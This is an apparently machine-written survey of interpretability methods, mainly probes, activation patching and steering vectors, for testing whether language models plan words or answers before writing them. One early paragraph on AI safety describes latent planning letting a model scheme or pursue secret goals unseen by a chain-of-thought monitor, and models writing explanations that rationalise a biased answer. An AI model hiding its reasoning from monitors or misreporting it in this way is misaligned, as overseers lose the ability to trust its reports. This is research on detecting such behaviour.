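# Probing and causal-intervention methods for detecting plans in network activations

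## What it means to find a plan in a network's activations

Large language models write text one small piece at a time, but some appear to represent certain words well before writing them. Researchers use two kinds of method to test whether they do. Probing reads information out of the numbers that a network computes as it runs, and causal intervention changes those numbers and records what happens to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test case, a rhyming couplet. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the words before it. Researchers want to know when the network selected that word.

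The model could have improvised, writing a plausible line and picking a rhyming word only at the end, or it could have represented "rabbit" before the second line began and written towards it. The finished couplet would look the same either way, so reading it can't show which happened. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation, but found that internal units standing for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and that altering them changed the line that followed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the result as evidence against the view that a next-token predictor can look only one token ahead.

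"Plan" is meant in a modest sense here. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) discuss a sceptical argument that a system which spends a constant amount of time on each token cannot do principled reasoning by itself. They accept that such arguments apply to planning inside the network, but reply that simpler, heuristic planning remains possible. People also have limited planning capacities, but they still plan ahead when they speak.

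The question matters partly because of AI safety. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read that text for signs of bad intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that the written reasoning can look benign if the harmful part takes place in the activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning as planning that a model does not put into words, and worry that it could let a model scheme, or pursue secret goals, without alerting a monitor. They observed little complex latent planning in the models they studied, which had up to 14 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a model that researchers have biased towards a wrong answer often writes an explanation that rationalises it. This suggests that the model reached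 the answer first and wrote the reasoning to fit.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. After the final layer, the network converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then outputs one token, adds it to the input and repeats the process. A line break is usually a token too, and much of the search for planned rhymes focuses on its activations.

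Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it. If x is the vector entering a layer, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the update, with normalisation left out, as

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

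where x″ goes on to the next layer, and attention(x) also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. The running sum at one token position is the residual stream. Because the layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. The same holds for a vector that a researcher adds by hand.

Attention lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. Any trace of "rabbit" at the line break must therefore come from the text up to that point and what the network learned in training, not from the end of the second line. Later positions can use what the network computed at the line break, so a representation formed there could affect every word of the second line.

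Information also moves only up through the layers, so if a representation first forms in layer 30 at the line break, only the layers above 30 can use it at later positions. Korbak and colleagues explain that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the network outputs a token and then takes it as input. They conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must pass through written text at some point. Choosing a rhyme one line ahead presumably doesn't need such a long chain, so it is a good candidate for a plan that never appears in writing.

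### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activation at one layer and position each time, and pair it with the property, such as the rhyme word the network went on to write. They train the probe on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activation's values. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the learned weights and offsets, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe does well on inputs it has not seen, the property is decodable at that layer and position.

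Probing comes largely from the study of language. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. They often could, but it was less clear what the presence of that information implied, and Barez and colleagues still urge care in drawing conclusions from it.

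Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information a probe can read. It requires two inputs that differ in a small but relevant way. Lincroft and colleagues use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The researcher records an activation from the Eiffel Tower run (the donor run), substitutes it for the activation at the same layer and matching position in the Colosseum run (the recipient run), and lets the recipient run finish. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change it; if the answer is still "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. With couplets, the donor's first line ends in a different sound from the recipient's, and the researcher checks whether the recipient's second line takes on the donor's rhyme. A planning site is a layer and position where changing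 the activation redirects the later outcome in this way.

Ablation removes a whole activation or a single feature, by setting it to zero or to an average value, to show what depends on it. A feature is a direction or unit that is active when one recognisable concept is present. Features are hard to find among a network's own neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, an auxiliary model that imitates a feed-forward block using many more units, most of which are zero for any given input. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 units per layer. The version that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million across all layers, and its features include the ones for "rabbit" and "habit".

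A steering vector is a direction in activation space that is added to a network's activations to push it towards an outcome. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the common method, which is to take the average activation over examples that show some concept and subtract the average over examples that do not. The residual stream carries the added vector into every later layer. Maar and colleagues, for instance, subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick" from the average for lines that rhyme with "pain". They add the result at a single token near the end of the first line and count how often the next line takes the new rhyme. Unlike patching, which inserts an activation that the network computed on some input, steering adds a direction at a strength that the researcher chooses, and the result may be a state that no natural input produces.

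### Three grades of claim

Researchers who report a plan may be claiming any of three things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

The weakest claim is **decodability**, which means that a probe can predict the outcome from earlier activations. This may be only weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens because the sequence is regular, but the task requires no planning.

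Real text has a version of the same problem. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, points out that the input to a deterministic model constrains all the activations that follow, so a probe may recover a future outcome from traces of the prompt. In the couplet, "grab it" is already in the text, so a probe at the line break might detect its sound and learn by itself that "rabbit" tends to follow, even if the network has not yet computed the rhyme.

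Activations may also contain information about the outcome that has no effect on it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by giving several models the first sentence of a story and asking for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first. They then patched that token, replacing its activations at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the original animal did not change. This is strong evidence against a plan held at that one position but weaker evidence against planning in general, since, as Hanna and Ameisen concede, several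 features might affect the choice and a researcher would have to change all of them to see a large effect. Ma and Rui found something similar in couplets. In most of the models they patched, the rhyme could be decoded at the line break, but replacing the activation there had almost no effect.

In **forward planning**, the early representation causes the outcome. Hanna and Ameisen require that a network given n input tokens have a representation of a token or concept t that causes it to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. Requiring k to be greater than 1 rules out the next token, which any language model has to represent before producing it. Only an intervention can support this causal claim. If the representation matters, removing it should make the outcome less likely, and replacing it with a representation of something else should make the network produce that instead.

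Hanna and Ameisen illustrate what can pass this test with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A network may already have a representation of Austin when it processes "Texas", two tokens before the city's name is due. If ablating that representation stops the network from writing "Austin", then the representation caused the later word, and the condition is met. Most people would still hesitate to call this a plan, because the network has only recalled a fact slightly before it was needed.

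**Backward planning** requires that the representation of the outcome also shape the tokens before it, so that they lead up to the outcome. The Texas example doesn't meet this requirement, because "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whichever city came next, and a network can predict it without any information about Austin. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this example with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. In the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found that the "rabbit" features at the line break also promoted the comparison "like a", several words before the rhyme.

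For Hanna and Ameisen, a network engages in latent planning only if it meets both conditions. Other researchers define planning differently, which can change what a result appears to show. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as the creation, at earlier positions, of representations that encode properties of later tokens. Taken literally, that is close to decodability. They require causation only for successful planning, in which the representations must bring about the goal tokens and the intermediate tokens must make those goal tokens more likely. An intervention can change the middle of a line without meeting this last requirement, and the change is evidence that the network was working towards the new ending only if the new middle makes that ending more likely.

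None of the three grades requires the network to have compared alternatives. Sion treats that question separately, distinguishing between information about a possible future, the computation that constructs it, and any influence on the final choice. A network could arrive at "rabbit" by comparing it with "habit", or through a stored association between a sound, a carrot and an animal that eats carrots. Either route could produce a representation that causes the rhyme and shapes the words before it, so telling them apart would require evidence about how the network arrived at the word.

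According to Sion, a failed detection shows only that one instrument did not find a plan in the cases it was applied to, and does not show that the network lacks the representation. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Claude 3.5 Haiku had improvised the others or had planned words for which their transcoder had no features.

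## Choosing a task that separates planning from improvising

A search for a plan can fail because the task doesn't require one. In the animal-story study, a continuation about a girl and her father polishing their car contained the words "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Hanna and Ameisen point out that many animals can be small and curious. The network could therefore have chosen "fox" only when it reached that word, and if it chose earlier, the preceding words would not show it. A generic continuation like this gives almost no evidence for or against backward planning.

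A more useful task has an outcome that researchers can score and a gap between that outcome and its cue, the part of the input that constrains it. The task also allows several acceptable outcomes, each with different intermediate steps.

Couplets are easy to score. Hanna and Ameisen looked up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary and checked whether the vowels and final consonants matched. They also tried ten Chinese sentences in which the model had to write a measure word (like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread") before a noun. These were harder to score because some had no single correct answer, so they could not use them to measure the models' ability.

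In the carrot couplet, six words separate the line break from "rabbit", which gives the network room to plan the rhyme. Ma and Rui call the last word of a couplet's first line r₁ and the last word of its second line r₂, and number each token by its distance from the line break. They can then measure how much information each position carries about r₂ before the network writes it.

If the cue allows only one outcome, information about the outcome is hard to distinguish from information about the cue, and there is no sensible alternative for an intervention to steer the network towards. Maar and colleagues therefore wrote some neutral questions, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", to which both "elephant" and "whale" are reasonable answers. Steering worked better on these than on questions that strongly suggested one noun. The two answers also require different intermediate steps, because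 "elephant" needs "an" before it and "whale" needs "a".

A task can have all these properties and still be unsuitable for a particular tool. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search for features that could locate plans in small transformers. Rhyme sounds had their own features, but types of code and cooking terms did not. The paper attributes this to how common poetry and nursery rhymes are in training data. It adds that the models may still plan when they write code or recipes, through mechanisms that do not break down into such features. Rhyme may therefore dominate this research partly because the tools work on it.

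### The tasks in use and their rival explanations

For every task there is some way for a network to succeed without a plan, and an experiment has to rule it out.

| Task | Example | How a network could succeed without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyming couplet | "…had to grab it" leads to "…a starving rabbit" | Choose a rhyme only at the last word, or look back at the first line when the rhyme is due |
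| "a" or "an" | "Someone who handles financial records is" leads to "an accountant" | Default to the commoner article, or treat "an accountant" as one long word |
| "is" or "are" | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" leads to "is 1" | Work out the verb without representing the number |
| Move in a game | A chess position leads to a move several turns later | Recognise a good move in each position as it arises |
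| Short program | A request to sort pairs by their second value leads to code containing "x[1]" | Continue familiar code one token at a time, or copy tokens from the request |

**Couplets** have the longest gap of the three language tasks in the table. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), if Claude had improvised the carrot couplet, researchers would have expected two parallel pathways behind the last word, one to make sure it made sense and the other to make sure it rhymed.

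Looking back at the cue is harder to distinguish from planning. In Alibaba's larger Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of the second line, direct attention to the end of the first line, and bring its rhyme sound forward. If a researcher changes the sound stored at the end of the first line, the final rhyme will change whether the network planned it or looked it up late. Intervening at the line break is more informative because the break is not part of the rhyming word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports such a test on open models, covering 444 pairs and 8,640 generated lines. Changes at the line break did not redirect the rhyme, but the same changes did redirect it when made just as the rhyme was due. The paper concludes that these models choose the rhyme when they write it.

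The **"a" or "an"** task has only two possible next words, so examples are easy to score and to produce in quantity. Hanna and Ameisen's dataset has 458 descriptions, of which 353 require "a". A network that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they report accuracy separately for each article. At best, the task shows planning one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge the objection that "an accountant" might function as a single word, but reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they also found planning.

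Maar and colleagues used a control to test whether steering changed only a model's choice of "is" or "are", or also the number it planned to write. Told "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost" and asked how many are left, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, normally answers "Now there are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. If steering had changed only the verb, and the number had followed from the verb, typing "is" into the prompt should also have produced "1". It never did, so the steering vector had apparently changed the planned number as well. This prompt was unusually responsive, though, and across the test questions steering changed "3" to "1" in only 9% of cases.

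Games have exact rules, and a researcher can often compute the best move. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reviews two earlier studies of game-playing networks. One found representations of good moves up to three half-moves ahead in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, and the other found that a network playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban encoded the sequence of pushes it needed. A strong player may also find good moves by recognising patterns, so the choice of positions matters a great deal. Results like these show that a network can learn to look ahead, but not that a language model does so when it writes prose.

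**Short programs** are closer to ordinary use of language models, and the distance between a token and any preparation for it varies between programs. Automatic tests can check whether a program works, but not which of its tokens the network might have planned. Many candidates, such as "for" or an opening bracket, already appear in the request.

### Labelling planning and improvisation in code

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that did not assume how far ahead a network plans. They used features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that convert an activation into a long list of mostly zero values, then rebuild the activation from it. Suppose the network is about to write the token yₙ and will later write yₘ. A feature active at an earlier position is a planning feature for yₘ if it meets two criteria.

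The first is **future-token encoding**. The researcher multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the network's final vector into token scores. The feature passes if yₘ is among the K highest-scoring tokens, where the researcher sets K.

The second is **precursor influence**. If h is the residual stream at the feature's layer and position, and d is the feature's direction, the researcher replaces h with

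h′ = h − αd

for some positive strength α, and lets the network write the continuation again. The feature passes if yₙ changes, at least one token between yₙ and yₘ changes, and yₘ disappears from the output.

A feature that encodes yₘ but affects it only when subtracted immediately before yₘ gets the label "improvisation". A feature that encodes no future token gets "neither". The last label, "can't say", applies when the future token is already in the prompt, so the network might only be attending to it there, or when the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

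These criteria are stricter than Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning in one way and looser in another. Read literally, they exclude "an accountant", because no token lies between the article and the noun. But they require only that the intermediate tokens change, not that those tokens were leading up to the outcome.

Testing every feature would be impractical. With 26 layers, 16,384 features per layer and 100 tokens, there are about 43 million combinations for one prompt (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently a slip). The pipeline narrows them down as follows:

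1. Find a small set of features that recovers at least 60% of the network's prediction of yₙ when all the others are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position.
2. Keep those that encode some future token, and group together the ones at the same layer and position that encode the same token. A group has about 50 members on average.
3. Subtract each whole group at a range of strengths and check for precursor influence.
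4. For groups that pass, work backwards through the positions to find the earliest one at which the subtraction still removes yₘ.
5. Test the remaining features again at the moment when yₘ is the next token, to identify improvisation.

Nainani and colleagues applied this to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. On the carrot prompt, the instruction-tuned version wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria at any point in the line. They inspected the features behind "habit" by hand and found one group that responded to sounds and another that responded to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last word. They conclude that the model improvised on a prompt where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. However, the first criterion tests for a particular word, so it could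 have missed a plan that specified only a sound.

The coding tasks came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python exercises. Of 60 exercises that the tuned model solved, 24 could be classified, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The model sometimes switched strategy from one token to the next. In one planning case, it had written `sorted(marks` and was about to add a comma, followed by code that sorts by the second value, `x[1]`. Subtracting features that encoded the "1" made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

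Another case shows a weakness in the criteria. The model solved "find the nth tetrahedral number" with the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and subtracting features for the "2" made it write a faulty recursive program. Nainani and colleagues trace this plan back to the word "find" in the request. But the model can't attend to later tokens, and "tetrahedral" comes after "find", so the activation at "find" can't contain a plan for that formula. The features may have been necessary for the later "2" without representing it. A feature can evidently pass both tests without being a plan, so it would be safer to accept a planning position only if it comes after the cue.

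The base model solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning exercises. In the tetrahedral case, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus-sign features produced the right answer. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. With so few exercises, the ones labelled as planning may also just have been harder.

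### Checks to make before looking at activations

The first check is whether the network can do the task at all. On the "a" or "an" task, the two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. On a Spanish version, which required choosing "el" or "la" before a noun, no model got more than about 60% of the "la" cases right, and few had features for the planned noun. The failure of interventions on the Spanish task is therefore weak evidence against planning in general.

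Researchers often filter out examples that are too hard. Maar and colleagues started with 100 nouns and 30 questions about each, kept only the questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and ended up with 20 nouns. Nainani and colleagues kept only exercises that the tuned model had solved. Filtering makes a plan easier to study, but the resulting frequencies describe the network's successes, not its behaviour on the whole task.

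The second check is for memorisation. If a network had seen a couplet in training, it could produce the ending from memory, and early information about the last word would then reflect recall rather than planning. Hanna and Ameisen avoided published poems by having Qwen-3 32B write 985 new first lines on 43 topics, from first love to urban life. MBPP is riskier because its exercises have been public since 2021, and Gemma-2-2B may have seen solutions to them. Researchers also choose familiar kinds of task on purpose, because models tend to be better at what was common in their training data, and this is in tension with avoiding memorised material.

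A third check is to supply the intermediate word and see whether the network can name the outcome. This separates a failure to plan from a failure to know the answer. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, Qwen-3 models above 4 billion parameters named the intended noun more than 80% of the time. In the "is" or "are" task, every model gave the right number after the right verb. The small models usually gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing sentences such as "there are 1 dog", so their poor choice of verb was not due to an inability to do the subtraction.

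The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, by contrast, tended to write "1" after a wrongly supplied "is", whatever the correct answer was. The control that Maar and colleagues used on Gemma would be inconclusive for these models, because the verb alone can change the number they write.

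## Training a probe for a future word, move or answer

Once a researcher has a task that the network can do without relying on memory, the next step is to find out how early its activations contain the outcome. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on each prompt and keep the continuation it writes.
2. Save its activations at a fixed set of layers and positions, all of them before the outcome appears.
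3. Label each activation with what the network went on to produce, such as a rhyme word, a chess move or the answer to a question.
4. Divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets, keeping everything that comes from one prompt in the same set.
5. Fit a separate probe for each layer and position on the training set, and use the validation set to choose between settings.
6. Report the score on the test set next to the score that guessing would get, with an interval around it.

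For a linear probe, step 5 means finding the W and b in

p = softmax(Wh + b)

that make the average of −log p(y) over the training set as small as possible. Here h is the activation, p lists a probability for each possible outcome, and p(y) is the probability the probe gives to the outcome that occurred. The quantity −log p(y) is close to zero when the probe is confident and right, and very large when it is confident and wrong.

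### Labels, positions and splits

The label should be the network's own output, even when that output is wrong, because a plan is for what the network will write. A probe trained on correct answers instead tests whether the activations contain the correct answer. The two kinds of probe can be told apart only on questions the network gets wrong. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained a probe on the answers that Qwen3-8B gave to multiple-choice questions. On the 102 test questions that the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time.

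A prompt has a single label only if it always leads to the same continuation. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore made each network output its most probable token at every step. For networks that sample tokens in proportion to their probability, they suggest averaging the label over about ten continuations or training the probe to predict a distribution.

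The meaning of a probe result depends on the position probed. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes this point about models that write out their reasoning before they act. A probe applied before the reasoning tests what was available at the start, while a probe applied at the end may succeed only because the answer already appears in the reasoning. It helps to compare several positions, which in a couplet might be the end of the first line, the line break and every word of the second line. The score should be high just before the network produces the outcome. If it is low even there, the probe is probably at fault. Han and colleagues reported no accuracies for one experiment because some of its probes finished training with a higher error than they had started with. They blamed the probe or its training rather than concluding that the information was absent.

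Step 4 matters most when one prompt yields several examples. Dong and colleagues made extra examples by cutting each response off at different points. They kept all copies of a story in the same set, training or test, because a probe could otherwise have scored well by memorising the story's outcome. Choosing a layer needs similar care, because a network may have 30 or more and the one with the best test score will be ahead partly by luck. *Why2Speak* avoids this by selecting the layer separately within each of ten splits of the data.

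### The type of probe and the score

A linear probe can do very little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the activation must contain the information in a fairly simple form. A small nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer:

p = softmax(W₂ max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

A probe with a hidden layer can find information that no single weighted sum would reveal, but it may also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Dong and colleagues tried hidden layers of 1 to 1,024 units. Scores levelled off at roughly 8 to 32 units, depending on what the probe was predicting.

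Even linear probes can overfit. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 values, so a linear probe for four outcomes has 16,388 parameters, often far more than there are training examples. Han and colleagues trained four larger probes on activations from before the start of the reasoning, the biggest with 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on the training examples rose with probe size from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 16% and 19%, about the same as guessing.

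Accuracy is a poor score when some outcomes are much commoner than others. Suppose that 70% of a network's stories introduce a dog and the rest introduce one of three other animals. A probe that always answers "dog" is 70% accurate. The F1 score for one animal combines precision P, the share of the probe's "dog" answers that are right, with recall R, the share of dog stories that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

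Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the animals. The probe that always answers "dog" gets zero for the other three, so its macro F1 is about 0.21. Dong and colleagues balanced their classes instead, which makes accuracy and F1 agree. For yes-or-no outcomes, many researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" example. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, however common each answer is.

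The standard error of an accuracy a on n independent test examples is √(a(1−a)/n). With 120 examples and an accuracy of 65%, the 95% interval runs from roughly 56% to 74%, so a difference of a few points between two layers could easily be due to chance. Positions within one response are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Han and colleagues therefore resampled whole questions, recalculated the result each time, and reported the range that covered most of the values. This interval still omits variation between training runs, which is why Dong and colleagues averaged over three runs.

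### From the next few tokens to the whole response

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, measured how much a single activation reveals about the tokens after the next one. For example, given "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model should write "New" and then "York", and the question is whether the activation at "in" already contains "York". Pal and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, using 100,000 tokens of ordinary text for training and another 1,000 for testing. In a middle layer, the probes identified the token after next between 20% and 30% of the time for most kinds of text. A baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens was correct 20.1% of the time.

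Pal and colleagues did much better with a different way of reading the activation. They inserted it into a run on a short artificial prompt, which they had trained to bring out the future tokens, and let the rest of the network process it. This gave the right token more than 48% of the time, though the network also received the intervening token ("New") as text, so the activation was not the only source of information. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the very next token was highest in the last layer. This suggests that some information about later tokens is separate from the preparation of the next one. They tested only one model, at places where it had predicted the next token correctly, and did not call what they found planning.

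Dong and colleagues did, and they looked much further ahead. They probed activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, for six attributes of the whole response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- the animal introduced in a story
- the option chosen in a multiple-choice question, after an explanation
- whether the chosen answer would be correct
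- whether the model would rightly agree or disagree with a factual statement

Dong and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on the base version of each. In the chat models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual response length was between 0.80 and 0.85, where 1 means a perfect ordering. In the base models it was between 0.41 and 0.64. For the number of steps, the correlations in both groups ranged from the mid-0.60s to the low 0.80s. The probes for the other four attributes did better than guessing. Probes also did better than the models did when the models were asked to estimate the length of their response or name the animal in advance. When the length probes were trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another, the correlations in the chat models fell to between 0.47 and 0.64, so some of what the probes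 had learned was evidently specific to the first collection.

Dong and colleagues interpret these results as strong evidence that models plan at least part of a response while processing the prompt. By planning they mean that activations encode a long-term attribute that does not simply follow from the next token. In their example, a model must answer yes or no in French or English. A probe could tell "oui" from "yes" by detecting the language of the first token, without any information about the answer. To block such shortcuts, they asked models to explain before answering, and discarded stories that named the animal in the first two words. They left to future work the question of whether the encoded information influences the response.

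Hanna and Ameisen took up that question in the animal-story experiment described earlier. They used probes with 64 hidden units and 1,000 opening sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. On Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, their probes scored close to the original result. Probes on Qwen-3 8B and 32B reached a macro F1 of nearly 0.6, while those on the other Qwen-3 models stayed below 0.5.

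Yet replacing the last-token activations with those from another prompt rarely produced that prompt's animal, even though later tokens that attended to this position received the new values. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases.

Dong and colleagues could reply in two ways. First, Llama-3 8B, the only one of their models in the test, responded to the swap more than the Qwen-3 models did, although still weakly. Second, the swap left all the earlier positions unchanged, and these may carry the same information. If a story opens beside a pond, several tokens may suggest a frog, and the network can still attend to them when it reaches the animal's name. But this second reply also weakens the case for a plan. If the network can work out the animal from the opening sentence when it needs the word, the information at the end of the prompt may just be a by-product of processing that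 sentence.

### Probing for an answer before the reasoning ends

Models that reason in writing before they answer write a lot of text between the question and the answer, and several studies have measured when a probe can first decode the answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed the last token before the reasoning in five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks had two possible answers, and the probe was the difference between two averages:

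w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The probe scored each new activation by its cosine similarity to the vector w. Cox and colleagues shuffled which option letter stood for "yes", so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for "A". AUROC was above 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most on deduction, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. This is what one would expect if the models worked out those answers during the reasoning. The AUROC scores are slightly too high because the best layer was chosen using the test questions.

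In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool. Before the first token of reasoning, AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end. The prompt may explain some of the early success, because one benchmark includes requests that come with no tools, and a probe could learn to detect the empty tool list. Steering along the difference between the average activations for calling and not calling a tool changed the decision in up to 79% of cases, so this direction does affect behaviour. But the researchers steered throughout the reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much of the decision was settled at the start.

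A linear probe failed on a larger model when it had to work anywhere in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall. A linear probe applied to single tokens predicted the model's final answer 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% for a probe trained on random labels. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and pools their activations, reached 88%. Boppana and colleagues infer that the network does not keep the answer available at every token. This is compatible with the success of Cox and colleagues' probes, which had to work at only one fixed position.

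Boppana and colleagues also had a second language model read the partial reasoning and predict the final answer. On MMLU, the probe was accurate from the start, long before the written reasoning revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step onwards. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model both started near chance and improved together. The early answers therefore seem to be a feature of easy questions.

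For a third measurement, which needed no probe, the researchers in the same study cut the model's reasoning short and made it answer at once. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) relies on this method. It asks for an answer at each step, finds the last point at which the answer changes, and counts the tokens that follow. Forcing an answer avoids the problems of training a probe, but it puts the model in an unusual situation and gives it some further computation before it answers. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the sudden interruption explains why their smaller models did badly under this method.

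Results differ on tasks that need step-by-step calculation. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model of their own on 12 tasks. One task asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. For Qwen3-32B, the probe gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5 until the model had counted the last digit, then 0.94. On knowledge questions, the probe found some information about the answer early on, but its predictions were less accurate than the model's own answers without reasoning. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the model has a vague impression of the answer at first, though the same gap would appear if the probe missed some of the information.

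Their results on length also bear on Dong and colleagues' findings. Early activations predicted how long the reasoning would be on the digit-counting task, but a longer input on that task requires more counting. The predictions were poor on a task where the length depended on the path between two points in a graph. A probe that predicts the length of a response may only be detecting how much the prompt asks for.

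Han and colleagues raise a more general problem, which is that a probe might seem to detect the final answer when it has detected only the next word. Reasoning often names several candidates before settling on one, and just before a name appears, the activation must contain the information the network needs to write it. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and took the activation immediately before the first mention of a wrong candidate, when the right answer had not yet appeared. A probe trained to predict the candidate about to be named was 97% accurate. Another, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was 22% accurate, compared with 19% for guessing.

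The order reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions. The probe for the final answer beat a constant guess by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the probe for the next option mentioned. The final answer was decodable even before the reasoning mentioned any option. Han and colleagues cannot say what caused the reversal, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed together. They recommend training both probes at the same position whenever the reasoning is about to name a candidate, and checking that the final answer is still decodable there.

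## Checking that a probe result is not an artefact

A probe can score above chance even when the network has no plan, because the probe itself may have learned to predict the outcome from the prompt, or it may be decoding information that the network never uses. Researchers have controls for both errors, and most take less work than an intervention. Researchers can also miss a plan if they train the probe on the wrong labels.

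### When the probe does the work

A probe at the line break may simply have memorised which rhyme word usually follows each first-line ending. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how easily a probe can memorise such pairs.

They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then calculated

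selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

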